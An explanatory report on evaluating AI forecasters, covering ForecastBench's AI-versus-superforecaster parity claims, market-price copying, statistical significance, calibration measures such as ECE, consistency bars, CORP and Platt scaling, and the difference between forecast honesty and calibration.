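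The index can also change when the forecasts don't, which is a bigger problem for readers. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The adjustment adds the average difficulty of ForecastBench's market questions back to every score, and Dominus traced the fall to a rise in that average.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
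| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty added back | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters were ahead of the market by the same amount on both dates. Comparing their April score of 80.3 with the August score of 76.6 for Cassi's system would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were still ahead.

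The change also hides how much the AI systems improved. The best AI entrant had an index of 75.8 in April, which corresponds to an error about 0.002 worse than the market's. At August's average difficulty, the same performance would have scored about 71.8. The best AI result therefore improved by nearly five points between April and August, although the published index rose by less than one.

Percentages calculated from adjusted scores have the same weakness. Good Judgment wrote in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. If August's average difficulty were added instead, the same forecasts would score 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI system's error would be about a third larger. The difference between two adjusted scores from the same day is meaningful, but their ratio changes with the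 average difficulty added to both, which is unrelated to either forecaster.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the dispute, since it sells human forecasts, but its objections are worth checking against the benchmark's design.

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute accepts that this makes the comparison less reliable. The objection is stronger for dataset questions, where comparing 2024 with 2026 relies on a series of older AI models. For market questions, the comparison relies on market forecasts, so it depends on the markets having been equally accurate in both periods. The superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, especially now that they can use AI.

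Good Judgment adds that developers now know which data series and templates the dataset questions use, and can prepare for them. The superforecasters could not do this in 2024. The institute planned to update these questions in autumn 2026.

Another objection, that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" instead of in teams, is only partly fair. Karger and colleagues gave each superforecaster 20 questions to answer individually. About halfway through the nine days, they let participants see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer additional ones. Each question received an average of about eight forecasts, and the benchmark uses their median. Good Judgment says that even its basic projects have at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with structured aggregation, people assigned to challenge the forecasts, and regular updates. The 2024 score therefore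 reflects a small group that conferred for a few days, and probably understates what a well-organised team could do.

A reader of Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, that comparing one AI model with the median of several superforecasters favours the people. That objection was reasonable for the GPT-4.5 comparison, but it applies less to the systems in the parity claim, because Cassi's system combines several models and xAI's entry in the January results averaged eight forecasts per question.

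Good Judgment also objects to the questions. It collects topics from decision-makers, while ForecastBench draws its questions automatically from forecasting platforms and data series. The institute argues that market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's emphasis has shifted somewhat since April, when the superforecasters led on market questions. At that time it described those questions as the category closest to its clients' needs, though it already noted that some resembled dataset questions.

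Automatic sampling stops anyone from picking questions to suit one side. But it can't make the questions representative of what governments and companies want to know, so parity on ForecastBench wouldn't establish parity on Good Judgment's client work. Good Judgment says that AI systems haven't matched its superforecasters on that work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores.

### Copying the market price

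For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from when it created the question set, usually ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant can do fairly well by just submitting that price.

GPT-4.5 came close to copying the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. Copying probably explains its lead, since a forecast close to an accurate price can score better than one reached by independent reasoning.

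Good Judgment suspects that the newer systems do something similar with more recent prices. Cassi's system does use them. According to Bastani and colleagues, it makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market price. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. In the January results, the version with this step had a Brier score almost 0.01 better than the version without it.

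The superforecasters had market prices too. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in their survey included a market price, and quoted a superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price therefore doesn't disqualify either side. A fairer test is whether a forecaster scores better than someone who only copies the price.

Dominus, a forum author, calculated the score that copying would produce. The result is one person's work, but Dominus published the code, and the same method reproduces the superforecasters' official score.

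| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's own model runs barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Having the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they still typically did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. Most other entrants did too, with 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scoring 70.9 or less.

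Copying prices alone can't explain the score of Cassi's system. If it had submitted the latest price on the due date every time, it would have scored about 72.3. The remaining 4.3 points came from better forecasts or from luck.

### Whether anyone beats the market

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions, to separate skill from luck. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

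Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 entries could plausibly be as accurate as the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate, about two would still look significantly better on an ordinary test. The two that did were Cassi's system, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). With the correction Dominus used, a single outstanding entry among the 527 would need a p-value below about 0.0001.

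Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still informative for these two, because the institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out in July. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's expert comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute chose because it was already leading, largely on the same questions. If 90 independent entries matched the market, there would be about a 30% chance that the best of them had a p-value of 0.004 or lower. Entries that share questions and underlying models aren't independent, so that figure is only a rough guide.

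The test was also stricter than Dominus's description suggests. Dominus writes that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the scores compare each entry with the later price on the due date. That later price was more accurate by about 0.008, so some entries may have beaten the price they were shown without passing the test.

Good Judgment calculated that the superforecasters led Polymarket by 0.015 on the Senate races. This is similar to their lead on ForecastBench, but it adds little evidence because it comes from only 16 related races.

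AI systems could be as good as superforecasters even though no entry beat the market after correction for 527 tests. The institute compared AI systems with people, while Dominus compared each of them with the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters could be equally good and both slightly better than the market, but by too little to remain statistically significant after the correction. They could also both be about as good as the market and have been lucky.

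Dominus's figures also give a rough idea of how large a gap could remain between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The 95% interval for the lead over the market runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for the system and from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters. Because they answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and the 95% interval for the difference between their leads runs from an AI lead of about 0.029 to a human lead of about 0.020. A human lead of 0.020 on market questions would be as large as the overall gap in October 2025, when nobody was claiming parity.

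The equivalence test described earlier leads to a similar conclusion. The 90% interval runs from an AI lead of about 0.025 to a human lead of about 0.016, so the data support equivalence on market questions only within a margin of about 0.025. That margin is too wide to be useful because it is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* gives another reason for caution. It covers 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026 and measures how much the log score improves when a forecaster's probabilities are added to a prediction based on the market price alone. The improvement was about 0.001 for leading language models and did not grow as the models became more capable. For superforecasters in the 2024 round, it was about 0.09, roughly the gain from giving the actual outcome a probability of 77% instead of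 70%.

This suggests that the superforecasters had information the market forecasts didn't reflect, while the language models mostly reproduced information the forecasts already contained. But the human figure comes from 23 people and 56 market questions in a single round, and the result for language models may not apply to systems like Cassi's. Outside entries that did their own research added somewhat more information, though that finding is fragile, according to the analysis.

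### Which versions of the claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that the best AI systems now score about as well on ForecastBench as superforecasters did in 2024. AI systems were clearly behind in the direct comparison that year, but the best AI result on market questions improved substantially between April and August 2026 alone. The Metaculus comparisons on shared questions also suggest that AI systems have come close to strong human forecasters, and Wilson found no significant gap there in summer 2026.

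The claim that AI and superforecasters are "statistically indistinguishable" is accurate but weak, because it would probably also be accurate if the superforecasters were ahead by 0.01. "Likely parity" is a reasonable best guess for these questions and this group of people. But the data don't establish that the scores are within a narrow margin of each other, and half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on only 57 settled market questions.

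The evidence that AI systems are better than superforecasters is strongest for dataset questions, where many AI submissions rank above the superforecasters. Even there, the comparison depends on preliminary scores and a chain of older models. For market questions, only one system leads, and its one-point lead is far too small to show that it is better.

In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people. This was a stronger claim than the one in the July announcement he cited, which described parity as the better interpretation. ForecastBench also can't support such a general claim because it had only yes/no questions, those settled so far were mostly short-range, and it included no superforecaster teams of the kind Good Judgment uses.

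Even a new superforecaster round might not give a precise answer. If the AI and human forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, 90 shared market questions would give a standard error of up to about 0.011, compared with about 0.012 for the present indirect comparison on market questions. The results could also take a long time, since 33 of the 90 market questions from July 2024 were still unsettled two years later.

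## Compare calibration across question sets

Because a Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, many studies of AI models report calibration separately. The calibration score also depends on which questions were asked, how many there were, and how the evaluator grouped the forecasts.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average forecast with the share of its questions that resolved Yes. A reliability diagram plots these shares against the average forecasts. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than the forecasts implied.

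Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over bins of (n ÷ N) × |average forecast − share settling Yes|,

where n is the number of forecasts in the bin and N is the total. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which uses ECE to assess AI forecasts of events, divides the scale into equal bins such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%. Three wider bins are enough to show the calculation.

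| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Settled Yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 40 | 10% | 6, or 15% | 5 points |
| 34–66% | 30 | 50% | 12, or 40% | 10 points |
| 67–100% | 30 | 90% | 21, or 70% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 points, or 0.11.

Some studies square the gaps, average them, and take the square root. This root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is 12.6 points here. Its square, 0.016, is the reliability term in Murphy's split of the Brier score. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins, so one study's ECE isn't comparable with another's RMS error.

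Studies also differ in which probability they use to measure calibration. In some, the model gives the probability of Yes, and in others it gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. A model that assigns Yes a 20% probability should report 20% in the first case, but 80% in the second if it answers No.

### Why calibration needs resolution beside it

A forecaster who always states the base rate has an ECE of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses such a forecaster as an example of perfect calibration with no ability to tell one case from another. That ability is the resolution term in Murphy's split.

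Suppose half the questions in a set have a 10% chance of settling Yes and half have a 90% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE of zero and an expected Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster says 20% on the first half and 80% on the second, which gives an ECE of 10 points and an expected Brier score of 0.10. The second forecaster is much more useful even though their forecasts are worse calibrated.

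A model's ECE can fall because the model has learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or only because it has learned to stay close to the base rate. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training reduced a model's ECE from 0.174 to 0.053. The reliability diagram shows that disruptions were more frequent where the trained model predicted a higher risk, so the model had learned more than to stay close to the base rate.

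Poor calibration can also hide useful information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open problems in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of solving each. Its estimates averaged 61.7% across 87 problems, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, a calibration error of about 51 percentage points. Yet when a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Someone deciding which problems to try first could use that ranking. However, the evidence for it is weaker than nine independent successes would provide, because five of the nine came from two groups of linked problems.

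### Why the same forecaster looks different on different questions

Suppose a model always assigns 90% confidence to its answer. Its calibration error is zero on a set of questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 80 points on a set it gets right 10% of the time. The model's confidence is the same on both sets, so calibration error depends on the question set as well as the forecaster.

Real models' calibration also varies by type of question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on several kinds of question, including some whose answers nobody could know. One model was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about looking up words, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Its overall calibration would change if the test contained a different mix of these questions.

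In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists found a similar pattern in people. They gave people questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were. People tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Much of the effect may be statistical. On a question with two options, the lowest sensible confidence is 50%, so if someone is guessing and is right half the time, any error in their stated confidence makes them look overconfident. If they are right every time, any error makes them look underconfident, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

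Sorting questions by results has the same effect. Suppose a person says 70% on 100 questions and gets 70 right, which is perfect calibration. An evaluator then labels the 50 questions that most people got wrong as "hard". If this person got 25 of the hard questions and 45 of the others right, they look overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 points on the rest.

Random error in stated confidence can also look like overconfidence. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and an 80% chance on the rest, and the confidence they state is randomly 10 points too high or too low. They say 90% only when their real chance is 80%, so they look overconfident on those answers even though their average confidence across all the questions is right.

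In 2000 the psychologists Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed the studies of two-option questions. They found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they allowed for statistical artefacts of this kind. They also found more overconfidence on questions that researchers had picked than on representative samples, and difficulty alone didn't explain the difference. Both findings matter for AI because developers often test models on questions picked for being hard.

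### What Humanity's Last Exam can show

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert-written questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Models answer each question and state their confidence. Questions went to human review only if several leading models got them wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and human reviewers then chose among them. The final set has 2,500 questions.

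A filter like this can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. The filter keeps the 100 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it has an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 90 points. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used in the filtering, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the older models.

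When the test came out, the models had accuracies below 10% and RMS calibration errors above 80 points. On the current leaderboard, the least accurate model gets 2.7% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 89. The most accurate gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39. A model whose confidence was always 93% would have errors of about 90 and 38 at those two accuracies. So the drop in calibration error could have come entirely from better answers, with no change in the models' confidence.

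Higher accuracy also lowers the maximum possible overconfidence. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the test's makers launched in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80% right. Even if it gave every answer 100% confidence, its calibration error would be only about 20 points.

Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46.4% right with a calibration error of 51, while another model gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. Further down, two models with accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% have errors of 72 and 34. The models in each pair answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, so the gaps in calibration error must come mostly from how they state their confidence.

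Some of the measured overconfidence comes from wrong answer keys. A question with a wrong key is especially likely to pass the filter, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Where they changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Over the full text-only set, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. Experts made the final decisions, but they saw answers from AI models, so the corrections may lean slightly towards answers that models tend to give.

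High calibration errors on this test are therefore good evidence that models are often overconfident on questions they can't answer. They are weak evidence about how overconfident the same models are on ordinary questions, and no evidence about their forecasts of future events.

Scale Labs also reads the original combination of low accuracy and high calibration error as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that was always wrong but gave 0% confidence would have no calibration error. That is true of calibration error alone, but when accuracy is below 10%, a model can have a calibration error above 80 points only by giving many wrong answers with high confidence.

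### How sampling noise inflates ECE

A perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never has an ECE of zero. If ten questions each have a 45% chance of settling Yes, the number that settle Yes will typically differ from the expected 4.5 by about 1.3, a gap of 13 percentage points. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps due to chance in different bins don't cancel out.

The following table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

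| Forecasts | Bins | Average ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

If people answer 100 questions and an AI system answers 1,000, the people could have three times the AI system's ECE even if both were perfectly calibrated, because chance adds more to ECE when there are fewer questions. It adds less when a forecaster mostly says 2% or 98%, because the outcomes of those questions vary less.

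Fewer bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. For example, a forecaster's 60% forecasts might come true 80% of the time, while an equal number of 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time. In a bin covering 60% to 80%, the average forecast and the observed frequency would both be 70%, so the bin would show no calibration error. It also matters where the bins are divided, because equal-width bins often leave some nearly empty, while bins with equal numbers of forecasts can group 40% and 65% forecasts together if few fall between them.

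An evaluator comparing two question sets should choose the bins before seeing the results and use the same bins for both sets. If one set is much larger, they can repeatedly draw random samples from it, each the size of the smaller set, and average the ECE over those samples.

Another useful check, which needs no bins, is to compare the average forecast with the base rate. Merkle and Hartman call this calibration in the large. It misses many faults, since forecasts that are too high on half the questions and too low on the rest can cancel out, but its sampling error is easy to calculate.

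### Consistency bars

In 2007 Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed a way to show on the reliability diagram how much scatter to expect from chance. The evaluator assumes that every forecast probability is correct. A computer then simulates an outcome for each question, so that a question with a forecast of 70% settles Yes in about 70% of the simulations, and calculates the frequency of Yes outcomes in each bin. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the frequencies in each bin form a vertical "consistency bar". If the real frequency falls outside the bar, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the forecasts and the outcomes in that bin.

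Nel's KalshiBench, a test of 300 prediction-market questions, has enough detail for an approximate version. These are four of the ten bins for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Settled Yes | Consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% | 0–14% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% | 40–73% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% | 47–82% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% | 85–100% |

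Chance could easily produce the 8-point gap in the third row. The other three frequencies fall outside their bars, as does the frequency in one of the six bins not shown. Chance alone would rarely put more than one of the ten outside, so Claude's miscalibration on these questions is probably real. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends but did not clearly lean towards Yes or No. They averaged 44%, and 40% of the questions settled Yes, a gap of about one and a half standard errors.

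The same simulation gives a baseline ECE of about 0.06, the average for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same forecasts as Claude. Claude's actual ECE was 0.120. Consistency bars assume that questions are independent, so they are too short when one event decides several questions.

### The CORP method

In 2021, Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan introduced CORP, a method that doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. An algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls, until it no longer falls anywhere.

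Suppose six questions have forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% and resolve No, Yes, No, No, Yes and Yes. The frequency of Yes falls after the 30% forecast, so the algorithm groups that forecast with the next two. One of the three questions in this group resolved Yes. The corrected forecasts are 0% for the first question, 33% for the next three and 100% for the last two.

The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.178 and the corrected ones 0.111, so CORP's measure of miscalibration is the difference, 0.067. Forecasting the base rate for every question would have scored 0.25, so the resolution is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. Two evaluators with the same data will always get the same figures from CORP, but they can get different figures from ECE.

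CORP doesn't remove sampling noise. It fits the corrected forecasts to the outcomes, so nearly every forecaster shows some miscalibration, and the 0.067 from six questions is almost no evidence of real miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram that work like consistency bars.

### Recalibration and its limits

If a forecaster's errors follow a stable pattern, an evaluator can correct them. Platt scaling, the usual method for AI forecasts, works on the log odds of a forecast f, which are ln(f ÷ (1 − f)):

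new log odds = a × old log odds + b.

Forecasts move towards 50% if a is below 1 and away from it if a is above 1. The term b shifts every forecast towards Yes or No. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 95% becomes 81% and one of 5% becomes 19%. On KalshiBench, this adjustment would have made Claude's forecasts well calibrated in its lowest bin and better calibrated in its highest.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to its bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, and both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as its slope parameter, a, is positive, so it can improve calibration but can't add information the forecasts lack.

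The values of a and b have to come from questions outside the test, because an evaluator who fits the correction to the test questions is using their answers to improve the forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends fitting the values on a held-out set.

Even a calibration correction estimated from held-out questions can fail on a different kind of question. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers on a hard set and is right 70% of the time. Changing 90% to 70% improves its Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.21. On an easier set, where it also assigns 90% but is right 90% of the time, the same correction worsens its score from 0.09 to 0.13.

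*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes, which are small programs that estimate whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Probes trained on English questions often still ranked questions usefully in other languages, but their probabilities were wrong by amounts that varied with the language. Training on several languages together reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The errors were sometimes in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the average, so good overall calibration didn't guarantee good calibration in any one language.

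For forecasts, the equivalent check is to fit the correction on some topics or months and test it on others. Developers also need to refit the correction when they change the underlying model, because the new model may make different errors.

### Results for AI forecasts of events after the training cutoff

Nel reports that all five models on KalshiBench were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude's ECE is reliable. As noted earlier, GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of Yes, and the other three models also often gave numbers that contradicted their answers.

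| Model | Times it answered No | Times it put Yes below 50% | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

Other figures in the study support this reading. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90%, its answer was wrong 28% of the time, yet only 34% of those questions settled Yes. Both figures can be correct only if GPT-5.2 answered No to many of the questions and reported its confidence in No.

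Applying CORP to GPT-5.2's binned results would merge 299 of its 300 forecasts into a single group with a frequency of 40%, the base rate. So if the forecasts were probabilities of Yes, they carried almost no information. If they were instead the model's confidence in its own answers, that confidence averaged about 80%, and the model was right 65% of the time. That would still be clear overconfidence, but by about 15 points on average rather than 40. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse depends largely on GPT-5.2's reported ECE, so these data don't support it.

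In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, Opus had a reliability term of 0.012 on the roughly 1,500 later questions, compared with about 0.020 for Claude's ten bins on KalshiBench. Noise alone would add about 0.006 with KalshiBench's 300 questions, and about 0.001 with 1,500 questions and ten bins. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.011 for Polymarket and 0.014 for KalshiBench, or typical gaps of 10 and 12 percentage points between forecasts and observed frequencies. The two tests therefore agree fairly well, although they used different questions and different versions of Opus.

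Training can improve calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 settled questions and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% settled Yes. They gave the model only news from before each forecast date. Its ECE was 0.110 before training and between 0.043 and 0.095 afterwards, depending on which of five proper scoring rules they used as the reward.

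Training with the logarithmic rule gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier rule, but the Brier-trained model had a slightly better Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653. Neither difference is large enough to choose between the rules. Turtel and colleagues took five forecasts on each of 965 questions, but the five forecasts on a question share one outcome, so the noise in ECE is closer to that of 965 forecasts than of 4,825. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an ECE of up to about 0.03 on such a test, and the logarithmic rule's 0.043 is not far above that.

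The models tested are no longer the strongest, and none of the three tests asked people to forecast the same questions. Nel compares the models with superforecasters, whose ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 comes from other questions. On KalshiBench, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Claude's spread of forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.06, so it would usually score worse than the superforecasters' range.

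Tests that put people and AI on the same questions have mostly used quizzes. In *ConfidenceBench*, one human tester had a Brier score of 0.105, within the top models' range of 0.102 to 0.105, but one person can't represent people in general. *GRACE* (2025) used teams of people, who answered questions as clues appeared one at a time. Its measure penalises a model most for confident mistakes made before many people knew the answer. The best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models. However, those models date from early 2025 or before, and recognising the answer to a quiz question is a different skill from forecasting an event.

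## Decide what the scores say about honesty

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't show whether forecasters are honest, meaning that they report what they believe. The two can look alike because readers can take a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% at face value. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguishes them in *What is a good forecast?*, which describes three ways in which a weather forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches the forecaster's best judgement, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision.

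Honesty is consistency in this sense, whereas Brier scores and calibration measure quality. A forecast can also have quality without value. The WMO working group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps hardly anyone.

Consistency is the hardest of the three to measure, because records of forecasts and outcomes rarely include the forecasters' private judgements. Brooks and Doswell (1996) evaluated weather forecasts in several ways but wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

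### How honesty and calibration come apart

Honest forecasts can score worse than dishonest ones. Suppose a forecaster sincerely gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and only 60 happen. The calibration error is 30 percentage points and the Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the forecaster had still believed 90% but said 60% every time because an employer disliked bold predictions, the calibration error would have been zero and the Brier score 0.24.

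A well-calibrated forecaster can also withhold what they know. Suppose a weather forecaster knows that there is an 80% chance of rain on 20 of the next 100 days and a 5% chance on the other 80. It should rain on about 20 days, so if the forecaster says 20% every day, they are well calibrated but conceal which days are likely to be wet. Their expected Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.07 for reporting the real chances. But a forecaster who knew only the base rate would also say 20% every day and have an expected score of 0.16, so we can't tell from the scores whether a forecaster is withholding information or doesn't have it.

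A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to reveal the 80% days, but the score doesn't show whether they did. Nane and Cooke likewise distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality in their review of scoring rules.

### Rain forecasts that were too high

The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, is a well-known example of a forecaster that seemed to exaggerate. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the channel's website with the rainfall at 42 places from November 2004 to January 2006. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

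Forecasters have a motive to exaggerate small chances of rain. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who points out that people blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind an unexpectedly dry day.

The rainfall data don't show that anyone exaggerated on purpose, though, and Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's editing software may have caused the bias. The channel's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fitted the new description. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent.

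The way Bickel and Kim checked the forecasts may also have contributed to the bias. They collected the forecasts in late morning and ignored any rain that had already fallen. If the channel's probability still covered the whole day, it would have been too high for the remaining hours. But this can't explain all of the bias, because the next-day forecasts were also too high, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the same-day forecasts.

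The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% forecasts is better evidence of a deliberate policy. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, studied almost 13 million forecasts by three providers from 2008 to 2010. By then the channel's average excess had mostly disappeared, but it still rarely said 50%. Its most common forecast eight days ahead was 60%. The channel avoided 50% on purpose, because it believed that users would take it as an admission of ignorance. But it rained only about 22% of the time, so users could have learned from a 50% forecast that rain was much more likely than usual.

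The WMO group says that overforecasting may be justified for rare events that have serious consequences if missed, such as fog at an airport. This makes sense for yes-or-no warnings, where the forecaster has to choose a threshold for the user, but users who get an honest probability can choose their own. Suppose covering a market stall costs $10 and rain would do $100 of damage to an uncovered one. The stallholder should cover it if the chance of rain is above 10%. If the real chance is 5.5% but the forecast is 20%, the stallholder spends $10 to avoid an expected loss of $5.50. Murphy also shows by example that consistency affects both the quality and the value of forecasts.

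By Murphy's standard, a forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain but says only that it will rain is also being inconsistent. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency".

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when forecasters want the best expected score, and a prize for first place gives them a different goal. Suppose 100 people all know that an event has a 60% chance, and the best score on that one question wins a prize. If they all say 60%, each has a 1% chance of winning a tie-break. If one of them says 61% instead, that person wins if the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 60%. If the highest rival forecast is 90%, the person has to say 91% to have the same chance of winning, and their expected Brier score worsens from 0.24, which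 they would get by saying 60%, to 0.34.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments created this incentive by paying only the top few forecasters. They also found that competition discouraged people from sharing what they knew. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing information helped their rivals.

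Delayed settlement can have a similar effect. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company. The forecaster expected to gain a lot of points if the answer was Yes, and said the question could settle No only years later, when they probably wouldn't care about their score. Such a forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of Yes even under a proper scoring rule.

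A platform that ranks people by their average Brier score can also reward them for skipping questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by forecasting any event with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know the chance exactly. They can protect their rank by skipping the questions where their knowledge might be most useful.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

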